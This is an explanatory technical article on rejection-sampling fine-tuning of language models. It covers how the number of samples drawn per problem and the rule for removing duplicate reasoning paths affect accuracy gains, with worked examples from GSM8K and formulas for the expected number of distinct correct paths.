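# How sampling budget and reasoning-path diversity drive the gains from rejection-sampling fine-tuning

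## What rejection-sampling fine-tuning is and how its gains are measured

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is a method for training a language model on solutions that a language model has written. It starts from a set of problems with known answers. A model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares every final answer with the known one, and the solutions that match go into a training set. The method suits mathematics, where answers are easy to check and worked solutions are scarce: most problem sets supply one human-written solution per problem, while a model can supply dozens. (The same abbreviation sometimes stands for reinforcement fine-tuning, a different technique.)

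Anyone who uses RFT has to decide how many solutions to sample. Sampling more takes more computation, and many of the extra correct solutions repeat ones already collected. The decision depends on how much a larger sampling budget improves accuracy, and how far that improvement depends on the samples including new ways of solving a problem.

### One problem through the loop

Yuan et al. (2023) named the procedure in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* and tested it at a range of sampling budgets. They used LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They first used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a pre-trained LLaMA model to reproduce the human-written solutions token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word).

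The fine-tuned model then generated *k* solutions to every training problem at a temperature of 0.7, where *k* is the sampling budget and went up to 100. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and all *k* solutions would be the same.

In one training problem, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and worked 50 minutes yesterday. The reference answer is 10. Yuan and colleagues print five sampled solutions, or reasoning paths, that reached it. One divides 12 by 60 to get 0.2 dollars a minute, then multiplies by 50. Another converts 50 minutes to 0.8333 of an hour and multiplies by 12. Two more do the calculation in one line, as 12 × 50 / 60 and as 12 × (50 / 60). The last reaches 10 by the same division as the first, but wrongly calls the result 0.2 dollars "an hour".

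The answer check would remove a path that stopped at 12 × 50 = 600 but keep the path with the wrong unit. A "correct path" is therefore one whose final answer matches, even if its steps contain mistakes. Yuan and colleagues also ran the calculations in each path through Python and discarded paths with bad arithmetic, but this check cannot catch a mislabelled quantity.

They kept one surviving path for each distinct list of equations, added these paths to the human-written solutions, and fine-tuned on the combined set. This second round of training started from the original pre-trained model, not the fine-tuned one that had generated the paths.

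### The training loss and the filtered distribution

The loss is the same as in SFT. Write $x$ for a problem, $y$ for a path with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{|y|}$, and $\mathcal{D}'$ for the combined training set. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model $p_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}'}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Fine-tuning gives every token of a kept path the same weight, so it trains the model to imitate the phrase "an hour" in the flawed babysitting solution as much as the arithmetic around it.

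What sets RFT apart is where the paths come from. Let $p_S(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the sampling model writes path $y$ for problem $x$, and let $P_S(x)$ be the total probability of all its paths that end in the right answer, in other words its pass rate on that problem. Before any removal of duplicates, the kept paths are draws from the filtered distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_S(y \mid x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ ends in the right answer}\}}{P_S(x)}.$$

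This is the sampler's own distribution conditioned on a correct answer. Paths with wrong answers get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative odds. If the model writes 12 × 50 / 60 six times as often as 12 × (50 / 60), the ratio in the filtered data is still six to one on average. Minimising the loss over many such draws brings $p_\theta$ as close to $q$ as the model allows in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

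*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the same scheme from expectation-maximization, a statistical algorithm for models with hidden variables. Sampling and filtering make up the expectation step, and fine-tuning makes up the maximization step. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, failed attempts contribute nothing to the gradient of the expected reward, so fine-tuning only on the correct attempts is also a crude form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning.

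One weakness of the summed loss is that it gives much more weight to problems that the model can already solve. With *k* = 100, a problem that the sampler solves 90% of the time contributes about 90 correct paths, while one that it solves 2% of the time contributes about two. To reduce this imbalance, Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 of the 32 solutions that they sampled for each mathematics problem. Removing duplicates has a similar effect, but it also makes the distribution of paths within each problem more even, so the deduplicated set no longer follows $q$ exactly.

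### Where the method came from

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop of generating, filtering and fine-tuning to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding, so each problem yielded at most one path per round. For problems that the model got wrong, they put the right answer into the prompt as a hint and asked the model to justify it, then trained on the result as if there had been no hint. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original model.

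Yuan and colleagues dropped STaR's hints, ran a single round, and sampled many paths per problem, which made it possible to study the sampling budget. Singh and colleagues brought back repeated rounds in a method they called ReST-EM and applied it to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models, on competition mathematics and programming. They left human-written solutions out of the training set. In preliminary tests, they found that STaR's hints led to many more paths with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

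By 2025 reinforcement learning had become the dominant way to train reasoning models, and researchers used RFT partly as a baseline. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested RAFT, an iterated form of RFT, with four samples per problem. RAFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that also trains on wrong answers, raised it to 56.3%.

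RFT has since become one stage of longer training pipelines. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's robotics and vision teams used it between two stages of reinforcement learning for a model meant to control robots. The model from the first stage generated four candidate solutions per query. The teams checked each answer, had a second model grade the reasoning, and favoured queries on which the candidates agreed. They kept about a million examples and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these and the remaining data that had only direct answers.

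The method is also used to train agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools. For agents, a "path" is the whole record of an attempt. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls RFT a standard method for training them. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a weather-reporting agent, describes a cap of two successful attempts per question, meant to stop repeated successes from dominating the data. These numbers are small compared with the 100 samples used in 2023. However, the recent pipelines spread their sampling over very large pools of queries, so their low budgets are weak evidence that a higher one would not help.

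### Sampler and learner

RFT involves two models, a sampler that generates the reasoning paths and a learner that trains on them. In the babysitting example, the sampler is a fine-tuned LLaMA model and the learner is the pre-trained model it came from. Such paths are self-generated, since the sampler and learner are the same model at two stages of training.

The paths can also be sampled from a stronger teacher model, which makes the procedure a form of distillation. In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, attempted tens of thousands of agent tasks, and its 40,820 successful attempts became the training data for Qwen3.5-9B.

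Fine-tuning on a teacher model's solutions may help for reasons other than diversity. The teacher may supply more varied reasoning paths, but it also solves problems that the learner cannot, and it may write better solutions. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the small PaLM 2-S on several solutions per problem from the large PaLM 2-L and got better results than with PaLM 2-S's own solutions. They attributed the advantage mainly to PaLM 2-L having solved more of the problems.

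The same ambiguity affects part of the 2023 evidence. Yuan and colleagues got their best result for LLaMA-7B, their smallest model, by pooling reasoning paths from four samplers. Two were larger than LLaMA-7B, and a third was a better-trained model of the same size. The pool held many more distinct paths than any single model produced, but some of the gain may be ordinary distillation.

### Measures and benchmarks

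The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single solution is correct, averaged over the test problems. Yuan and colleagues estimated it from one greedy solution per problem and called the result maj1@1, while Xiong and colleagues averaged the accuracy of 16 solutions sampled at temperature 1.0. The two procedures measure slightly different things, because greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable next token.

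Majority-vote accuracy scores the most frequent answer among many samples. For LLaMA-7B after plain SFT, voting over 100 samples raised GSM8K accuracy from 35.9% to 48.7%. Pass@k is a looser measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* samples is right. For a problem with pass rate *p*, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 20% and its pass@10 is 89%. Majority voting will probably succeed if the wrong answers are spread over many values, and will probably fail if half of all samples share one wrong answer. A training method can therefore improve one measure without improving the others. In RFT, pass@k on the training problems also gives the coverage, which is the share of problems that will have at least one path in the training set.

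Three benchmarks recur in the literature. GSM8K has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems, each needing two to eight steps. MATH has 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems, which are harder and come from competitions. Many later papers test on a 500-problem subset called MATH500. AIME is an American invitational contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year. GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, though OpenAI acknowledged that some of the data had been in its training set. GSM8K therefore no longer distinguishes between leading models, but researchers can still use it to measure how a change in training affects a small model.

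### How large a gain has to be

Every accuracy carries sampling error because a test set is a sample of all the problems that someone could have written. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of test problems (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at an accuracy near 50% the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/1319}$, or about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy.

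| Test set | Problems | Standard error near 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 points | ± 2.7 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.7 points | ± 1.4 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 2.2 points | ± 4.4 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 points | ± 17.9 points |

The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. If each model scores near 50% on GSM8K, the difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and a gap below 3.8 points could be chance. Miller recommends comparing the models problem by problem, which cancels the variation they share because the same problems are usually hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the threshold falls to about 2.7 points. Published RFT tables rarely include the data needed for this calculation, so a gap of one or two points between neighbouring sampling budgets on GSM8K is weak evidence by itself.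 A steady trend across several budgets and models is better evidence.

Drawing several answers per problem helps only up to a point, because the number of problems is still small. Miller gives an example where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and finds that repeated sampling can remove at most two thirds of the variance. By the same formula, 16 answers to each AIME problem would still leave an interval of about ± 11 points. Xiong and colleagues left AIME 2024 out of their evaluation because the trend on its 30 problems was too noisy for every algorithm they tried.

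None of these intervals covers variation in training. Two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models if the examples are in a different random order. Singh and colleagues saw accuracy on MATH dip slightly when they increased the number of training problems from 2,000 to 4,000, and suspected this kind of variance. Because of the cost, they did not repeat the runs to check.

### The quantities in the chain

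Four quantities link the sampling budget to the result: the number of samples drawn per problem, the number of correct paths among them, the number of distinct correct paths, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues report all four for LLaMA-7B on GSM8K. With 100 samples per problem, an average of 53.3 paths were correct, and 5.25 of those were distinct under the equation-list rule. Accuracy rose from 35.9% after SFT to 41.7% after RFT, a gap of about three standard errors.

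Across the whole training set, that gives about 747,000 samples, of which about 398,000 are correct paths and about 39,000 are distinct correct paths. The first reduction depends on the sampler's pass rate. The second depends on how varied the correct solutions are and how strictly the rule separates them. It is proportionally much larger, since about nine in ten correct paths repeated a list of equations already found in another path for the same problem.

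## What counts as a distinct path and how duplicates are removed

The figure of nine repeats in every ten correct paths depends on what counts as a repeat. There are far fewer repeats if only word-for-word copies count, and more if solutions only need to share a general method. Yuan and colleagues used a rule between these extremes, comparing the equations in each path.

### Selecting paths by their equations

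The human-written solutions in GSM8K mark each calculation with double angle brackets, and a model fine-tuned on them learns to do the same. A short program can therefore find the equations in a sampled path. For each training problem, the selection algorithm goes through the correct paths one at a time:

1. It extracts the marked equations, deletes all spaces, and joins the equations into one string with a special symbol between them.
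2. If no path kept so far has this string, it keeps the new path.
3. If a kept path already has this string, it keeps whichever of the two texts is less similar to the other kept paths.

The third step uses Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Going from "earns" to "earned" takes two edits. Write $r$ for the new path, $r'$ for the kept path with the same string, $K$ for the other kept paths, and $d$ for the edit distance. The new path replaces the old one if

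$$\sum_{u \in K} d(r, u) > \sum_{u \in K} d(r', u).$$

The algorithm keeps as many paths as there are different strings, whatever order the samples come in. The order can affect which wording it keeps, because it only measures distances to the paths it has kept so far. The tie-break also tends to favour longer solutions, since the edit distance between two texts is at least the difference in their lengths.

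Yuan and colleagues used edit distance because they expected dissimilar paths to help the model generalise. They did not compare selecting paths this way with picking them at random. Their closest evidence comes from a different experiment, in which they trained a model to revise sampled solutions. The model did better when each training example used the sample farthest by edit distance from the human-written solution.

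### The babysitting problem under this rule

The five printed solutions to the babysitting problem (50 minutes at 12 dollars an hour) give these strings, with a semicolon as the separator:

| What the path does | Equation string |
|---|---|
| Finds the pay per minute, mislabels it "an hour", multiplies by 50 | `12/60=0.2;0.2*50=10` |
| Finds the pay per minute, multiplies 50 by it | `12/60=0.2;50*0.2=10` |
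| Converts 50 minutes to a fraction of an hour, multiplies 12 by it | `50/60=0.8333;12*0.8333=10` |
| Multiplies 12 by 50 and divides by 60 in one line | `12*50/60=10` |
| Multiplies 12 by the fraction 50/60 in one line | `12*(50/60)=10` |

All five strings differ, so the algorithm keeps all five paths. A teacher would probably see at most three methods. The two paths that find the pay per minute differ only in the order of the factors in their last equation. The path that multiplies 12 by 50/60 in one line uses the same method as the path that calculates 0.8333 separately.

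Suppose the model also wrote: "One minute pays 12 / 60 = 0.2 dollars, so 50 minutes pay 50 * 0.2 = 10 dollars." This has the same equation string as the correctly labelled per-minute path, so only one of the two can stay. The algorithm would sum each text's edit distances to the other four kept paths and keep the text with the larger total. This comparison doesn't check whether the text is right, so the path with the wrong unit could have replaced the correctly labelled one if it had written 50 * 0.2 instead of 0.2 * 50.

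Yuan and colleagues deliberately counted reordered calculations as distinct paths. Under their rule, 3 + 4 = 7 differs from 4 + 3 = 7, and adding 1 and 2 before 4 differs from adding 1 and 4 before 2. They argued that models benefit from learning that the order can change, and that this is hard to learn from one path per problem. The argument is plausible, but they did not test a stricter rule that merges reorderings.

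The definition of a distinct path can greatly affect the count. To add three different numbers in two steps, a solver can write the first sum in six ways (three possible pairs, each in two orders) and the second in two, so the same simple idea can produce 12 "distinct" paths.

### Where equation lists mislead

Like reordering, small differences in notation make paths count as distinct. The algorithm removes spaces but does not convert numbers to a standard form, so a path with 8 × .25 and a path with 8 × 0.25 have different strings.

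The opposite error happens when different reasoning leads to the same equation. A solver might write 12 × 50 / 60 because 50 minutes is 50/60 of an hour, or because each of the 50 minutes pays 12/60 of a dollar. The algorithm keeps only one of these explanations.

Flawed reasoning is a more serious problem. In another of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a German class starts with 8 students and 8 more join. A fourth of the newcomers drop out and 2 other students leave, so 12 remain. After several more changes, the answer is 19. One sampled path is correct. Another subtracts a fourth of all 16 students and omits the 2 who left, but still gets 12 because the errors cancel. A third path has only 10 students at this point, omits 2 later dropouts, adds 10 students for no reason, and still ends at 19. All three paths pass the answer check and have different equation lists, so none is removed as a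 duplicate.

Deduplication can increase the share of flawed paths that reach the right answer in the training set, because mistakes often produce unusual equations. Suppose 50 paths reach the right answer, 45 with the same sound list of equations and 5 with different flawed lists. The flawed paths make up 10% of the set before deduplication and 83% after. Yuan and colleagues judged the filtered paths to be about as good as human-written solutions, but they did not report an error rate, and two of the three German-class paths they printed are wrong.

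The method also requires equations to be marked. Most mathematical writing has no such marks, and much of it consists of algebra, geometry or case analysis rather than arithmetic. A path with no marked equations produces an empty string, so all such paths for a problem would count as duplicates, however much they differed.

### Matching text, vectors and program structure

Exact matching of the full text doesn't need marks, but it removes only verbatim copies, which are fairly common among short solutions and almost absent among long ones. Suppose that two samples that have been identical so far have probability $q$ of continuing with the same token. They then stay identical for $L$ tokens with probability $q^L$. With $q = 0.99$, this is 27% for a typical GSM8K solution of roughly 130 tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and for 5,000 tokens the probability is about $10^{-22}$.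 Even with $q = 0.999$, it is below 1%.

Comparing equation lists has the same problem with long reasoning traces, which include false starts and repeated checks. If each equation has a 90% chance of matching, a two-equation list matches 81% of the time and a 40-equation list matches 1.5% of the time. Under either rule, nearly every long trace counts as distinct, so the number of distinct paths is close to the number of correct ones and adds little information.

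Long traces can still lack variety. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, examined 1,600 mathematics problems from OpenThoughts3, a public dataset with 16 long solutions to each problem. Each of the 1,600 had at least ten solutions that passed a quality screen. A language model, Qwen3-14B, read summaries of the solutions and judged that for 58% of the problems, they all followed essentially the same strategy. String matching would almost certainly have kept all of these solutions.

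Partial overlap is a looser test than exact matching. Two texts that share many n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, are similar in wording. Self-BLEU scores the n-gram overlap between each text in a set and the others, so a lower score means more variety. Because it measures wording, it can disagree with measures of method. Ju and colleagues compared a model trained on one solution to each of 300 problems with a model trained on three random solutions to each of 100 problems. On test problems that the models solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, the one-solution model's outputs were more varied by Self-BLEU, but the three-solution model's outputs were slightly more varied by a metric that Ju and colleagues had designed to compare methods.

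An embedding model turns a text into a vector that is meant to capture its meaning rather than its exact wording. The cosine distance between two vectors (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) is small when the texts are similar in content. However, the vector for a whole solution mixes its strategy with its numbers and writing style, so two solutions that use the same method can be far apart because one is wordy and the other terse.

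Programs can be compared by their syntax trees. A parser turns each program into a tree that leaves out spacing and comments, and a script can then rename the variables in a standard way, so that programs differing only in layout and variable names have the same tree. Like a comparison of equation lists, this method is sensitive to order, so swapping two independent lines changes the tree. It also counts a hand-written loop and a library function that does the same job as different. Running the programs does not show which ones are duplicates, because every program that RFT keeps has already passed the same tests.

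### Reasoning Path Divergence

Ju and colleagues designed Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD) to compare the methods in long solutions while ignoring most of the wording. Qwen3-14B is first prompted to reduce each solution to three to five steps that are specific about the method but leave out the numbers. For a problem about two pipes filling a tank, "combine the individual rates" is at the right level, while "use a formula" is too vague and "calculate 1/3 + 1/6" is too concrete.

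An embedding model then turns each step into a vector. Let the shorter list have steps $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the longer list have steps $b_1, \dots, b_n$. For every step in the shorter list, RPD finds the closest step in the longer list, and then averages these distances:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\min_{1 \le j \le n}\bigl(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\bigr).$$

For example, if the closest distances for a three-step summary are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45, the RPD is their mean, 0.20. Most of that comes from the third step, which has no good counterpart.

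The order of the steps does not affect the score, whereas it did matter under the 2023 rule. The two per-minute babysitting solutions should get nearly the same summary and therefore a score close to zero. A more detailed version of the same solution should also score low, because each step in the shorter summary will have a close match in the longer one.

The formula ignores unmatched steps in the longer list. Suppose one trace solves a geometry problem with coordinates, and another does the same and then confirms the answer with similar triangles. The score could be close to zero even though only the second trace uses similar triangles. This could happen regularly, because long traces often try more than one approach.

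To test the metric, Ju and colleagues used several methods to pick the pair of solutions that looked most different for each of 100 problems. A separate language model, which they had checked against human annotators, judged whether the two solutions in each pair used different strategies.

| How the pair was chosen | Pairs with different strategies |
|---|---|
| At random | 27% |
| Embeddings of the full texts | 40% |
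| Qwen3-14B reading all the summaries | 44% |
| Embeddings of whole summaries | 48% |
| RPD | 53% |

With 100 problems, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points. RPD is clearly better than random choice, but its 5-point lead over embeddings of whole summaries could easily be due to chance. Its 13-point lead over embeddings of full texts is borderline significant without a problem-by-problem comparison. Most of the improvement may therefore come from summarising the solutions before comparing them, and less from matching individual steps.

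The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that 58% of the problems had only one strategy. If that held for these 100 problems, which came from the same pool, no method could have found different strategies for more than about 42 of them. Chance could explain part of the gap, but the two judging procedures probably used different standards for what counts as a different strategy. The number of distinct methods counted depends on the judge and its instructions, even when the judge is a capable language model.

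RPD measures how much solutions differ, so a separate rule is needed to decide which ones to keep. Ju and colleagues fixed the number of solutions per problem and chose them greedily, each time adding the solution with the highest average RPD from those already chosen. They also ranked problems by how much their solutions varied, scoring each problem by the largest average distance between one solution and all the others. This score picks up a rare alternative that the mean over all pairs would hide. If nine of ten solutions are identical and the tenth is at distance 0.5 from each, the largest average is 0.5, while the mean over all pairs is 0.1.

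This method is much slower than string matching. Ju and colleagues measured about 1.7 seconds of processing per solution. At that rate, the roughly 398,000 correct paths from the LLaMA-7B experiment would take nearly eight days, though GSM8K solutions are much shorter than the ones they timed and would each take less time.

### The Vendi score

RPD compares two solutions at a time. The Vendi score measures the diversity of a whole set and expresses it as an effective number of different items. It starts from a matrix of similarities between all pairs of *n* items, where each item has similarity 1 with itself. After dividing the matrix by *n*, its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

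$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

If all $n$ items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two items have anything in common, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

The Vendi score accounts for how often each kind of path occurs, unlike a count of distinct strings. If 100 paths are split evenly between two completely different methods, the score is 2. If 90 paths use one method and 10 use the other, the score falls to about 1.4, although the number of distinct methods is 2 in both cases.

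RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, built a dataset in which two paths are distinct because they came from different instructions. They prompted Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct to solve GSM8K training problems with up to 64 problem-solving approaches from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backward from the goal. For each problem and approach, they sampled 128 candidates, discarded those with wrong answers, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest for following the approach.

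RRV and colleagues converted each solution to an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its problem, so that the shared question would not make all the solutions look alike. From the similarities between solutions, they calculated Vendi scores, which estimate the effective number of distinct solutions. Two approaches per problem scored 1.99, 16 scored 13.81, and 64 scored 40.56. The widening gap between the score and the number of approaches indicates overlap, which they expected between approaches such as using an analogy and solving an auxiliary problem. Sixteen solutions per problem from QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model, scored 10.95, lower than the 13.81 for 16 approaches.

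These scores measure how much the solutions differ, not how many separate methods they use. Subtracting the average removes whatever the solutions share, including a method, so a set of solutions that all used one method could still get a high score if their wording varied in unrelated ways. The comparison with QwQ-32B is more informative than either number alone, but it may also partly reflect differences in style.

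### Caps on the number of paths

A simpler policy is to limit how many correct paths each problem can contribute. Singh and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each programming problem but applied the same limit of 10 that they used for mathematics. The limit only guarantees a balance between problems, although they wrote that it ensures diversity in the training data. It does not check whether the ten solutions to one problem differ. If 90% of the correct paths for a problem use the same method, ten chosen at random will all use it about 35% of the time.

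Agent training uses tighter caps, such as the limit of two successful attempts per question in *Zephyrus-R1*. An agent's record of tool calls and results is usually long, so string matching would rarely find a duplicate, while a cap can be applied without defining similarity.

The strictest cap is one path per problem. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* to train models that recommend short videos. The models read a user's history and a list of candidate videos, write a rationale, and rank the candidates. For each training prompt, Tang and colleagues sampled eight responses and kept the first valid one that put the video the user had engaged with at the top and did not copy the list's original order. They dropped prompts with no such response.

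The kept response is the first success rather than the most unusual one, so it is a single draw from the filtered distribution and probably follows the model's most common line of reasoning. A larger sampling budget then only increases the number of prompts that have an example, because no prompt gets more than one.

This version of RFT made no measurable difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, and it slightly worsened an 8-billion-parameter one. Tang and colleagues did not try keeping more responses per prompt, so their experiment cannot show whether the lack of variety caused these results.

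## How many distinct correct paths a sampling budget yields

Any rule for spotting duplicates sorts a problem's correct paths into kinds. The number of distinct paths in a batch of samples is the number of kinds that appear at least once, and a short formula predicts it.

### The yield for one problem

Suppose a single sample is correct and of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the samples are independent, all $k$ of them miss that kind with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. Adding up the chances of finding each kind gives the expected number of distinct correct paths:

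$$D_k = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

The problem's pass rate is $p = \sum_i p_i$, so its pass@k is $C_k = 1-(1-p)^k$, which averages over all problems to the coverage.

Take a problem with four kinds of correct path, which have probabilities of 0.40, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.005. Its pass rate is 50.5%.

| Samples | Chance of at least one correct path | Expected correct paths | Expected distinct paths |
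|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 505 | 4.0 |

Ten samples almost guarantee a correct path, but on average they find fewer than two of the four kinds. A hundred samples contain about 50 correct paths, roughly 40 of them of the commonest kind, and still miss the rarest kind 61% of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for pass rates that also applies to kinds: with *n* samples, anything rarer than 1 in *n* will probably look as if it never happens. (At exactly 1 in *n*, the chance of missing it is about 37%.)

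After $k$ samples, the chance that the next one brings a new kind is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^k$. In the example, this is 5.8% after 10 samples and 0.6% after 100. The $p_i$ are unknown in practice, but dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of samples gives a simple estimate of this chance. If three kinds have appeared exactly once in 100 samples, the next sample has about a 3% chance of adding a new kind.

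Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) tests such estimators on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. Its new estimator came close to the distinct-word total using 20% of the text. Before drawing more samples, someone running RFT could use the same approach to estimate how many distinct correct paths those samples would add.

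A large pool of samples also shows what a smaller budget would have found. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives the calculation. If kind $i$ appears $n_i$ times among $N$ samples, a random $k$ of them miss it with probability

$$q_i = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-n_i-j}{N-j},$$

and the expected number of distinct paths among the $k$ is the sum of $1-q_i$ over all kinds. For example, a kind that appears twice in 100 samples has a 19% chance of appearing in a random 10 of them. Wrong answers stay in the pool because they use up budget too. Leaving them out and drawing only from the correct paths gives a different measure, which compares the variety of two samplers at the same number of correct paths.

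### The yields measured in 2023

Yuan and colleagues used their equation-list rule to count distinct paths per problem on GSM8K at seven sampling budgets. The last column gives the approximate size of the training sets for the 7B and 13B models.

| Samples (*k*) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-33B | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 15,000 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 1.28 | 18,000 |
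| 12 | 2.20 | 1.46 | 22,000 |
| 25 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 28,000 |
| 50 | 3.94 | 2.19 | 35,000 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.78 | 47,000 |

The values for LLaMA-13B and for the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA 2 are all within 0.1 of those for LLaMA-7B.

The top row's average of 1.17 paths per problem must include the human-written solution, because one sample yields at most one path. Yuan and colleagues do not state this, but the sizes of their training sets fit it. The 12,000 examples for 7,473 problems average 1.6 per problem, which would be one human solution plus a correct sample for about 60% of the problems. The average of 1.17 is lower, apparently because a sampled path and the human solution count as one when their equations match. About 53% of LLaMA-7B's samples were correct, but only 17% of all samples added a new list of equations, so roughly two thirds of the correct ones repeated the human solution's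 equations.

At *k* = 100, the training set has 6.3 examples per problem, made up of one human solution and about 5.3 sampled paths. With this many samples, at least one almost always uses the same equations as the human solution, so counting that solution hardly changes the figure of 5.25 distinct paths per problem.

Each of the last three steps in the table roughly doubles the budget and raises LLaMA-7B's total by about a third. Successive doublings from 3 samples upward add 0.30, 0.46, 0.73, 1.01 and 1.31 distinct paths. Up to 100 samples, the yield grows roughly as $k^{0.4}$, which is slow but faster than logarithmic. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the number of samples has to grow exponentially to increase the number of distinct paths, but if that were strictly true, each doubling would add the same number of paths.

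This pattern requires many rare kinds. When the budget doubles from $k$ to $2k$, kind $i$ adds $(1-p_i)^k-(1-p_i)^{2k}$ to the expected yield, which is at most a quarter. LLaMA-7B's gain of 1.31 between 50 and 100 samples therefore requires at least five kinds per problem on average, even if each has the probability that maximizes its contribution, about 1.4%. The four-kind example adds only 0.42 over the same range. Many of the rare kinds on GSM8K are probably reordered versions of common solutions, since the equation-list rule counts these separately.

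New paths also become rarer as the sampling budget grows. LLaMA-7B produces about one new path for every 7 extra samples when the budget rises from 1 to 3, but only one for every 38 when it rises from 50 to 100.

A stricter rule for which paths count as distinct would flatten the curve sooner. In *GuidedSampling* (2025), a language model labelled each sampled solution with its core concept or theorem. For 64% of the questions, the samples used fewer than three concepts, and for 36% they used just one. If a problem has only one kind of solution, every correct path after the first would count as a repeat.

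### Coverage and paths per solved problem

A larger budget can solve more problems at least once, and it can find more paths for each solved problem. The expected yield is the product of these two quantities:

$$D_k = C_k \times (\text{expected distinct paths, given at least one}).$$

In the four-kind example, the chance of finding a correct path is already 99.9% at 10 samples, so almost all further growth comes from finding extra distinct paths. Coverage matters more on a much harder problem, such as one where each of the four probabilities is 100 times smaller and the pass rate is about 0.5%. Going from 100 to 200 samples there raises the chance of solving the problem from 40% to 64%, but raises the average number of distinct correct paths when it is solved only from 1.09 to 1.18.

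In the 2023 experiments, the training set already had a human-written solution to every problem, so sampling more paths could add solutions but not problems. Yuan and colleagues therefore measured only the effect of having more paths per problem. Without the human solutions, a larger budget would also have added problems, because the sampler would have solved some that it failed to solve with a smaller budget.

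How much coverage can grow with more samples depends on how pass rates vary between problems. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. For about 40% of the problems, almost every sample was correct, and for about 18%, almost none were. Extra samples cannot raise coverage on the easy problems, and a small budget finds few correct paths for the hard ones.

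This variation also explains why coverage rises slowly across a whole dataset. For a single problem, the chance of having no correct path falls exponentially with the number of samples, $k$. In a mixed set, the easy problems are soon solved, and those left have lower and lower pass rates. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage often follows an exponentiated power law, in which the logarithm of coverage approaches zero as a power of $k$. Some curves fit this law poorly, including the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs.

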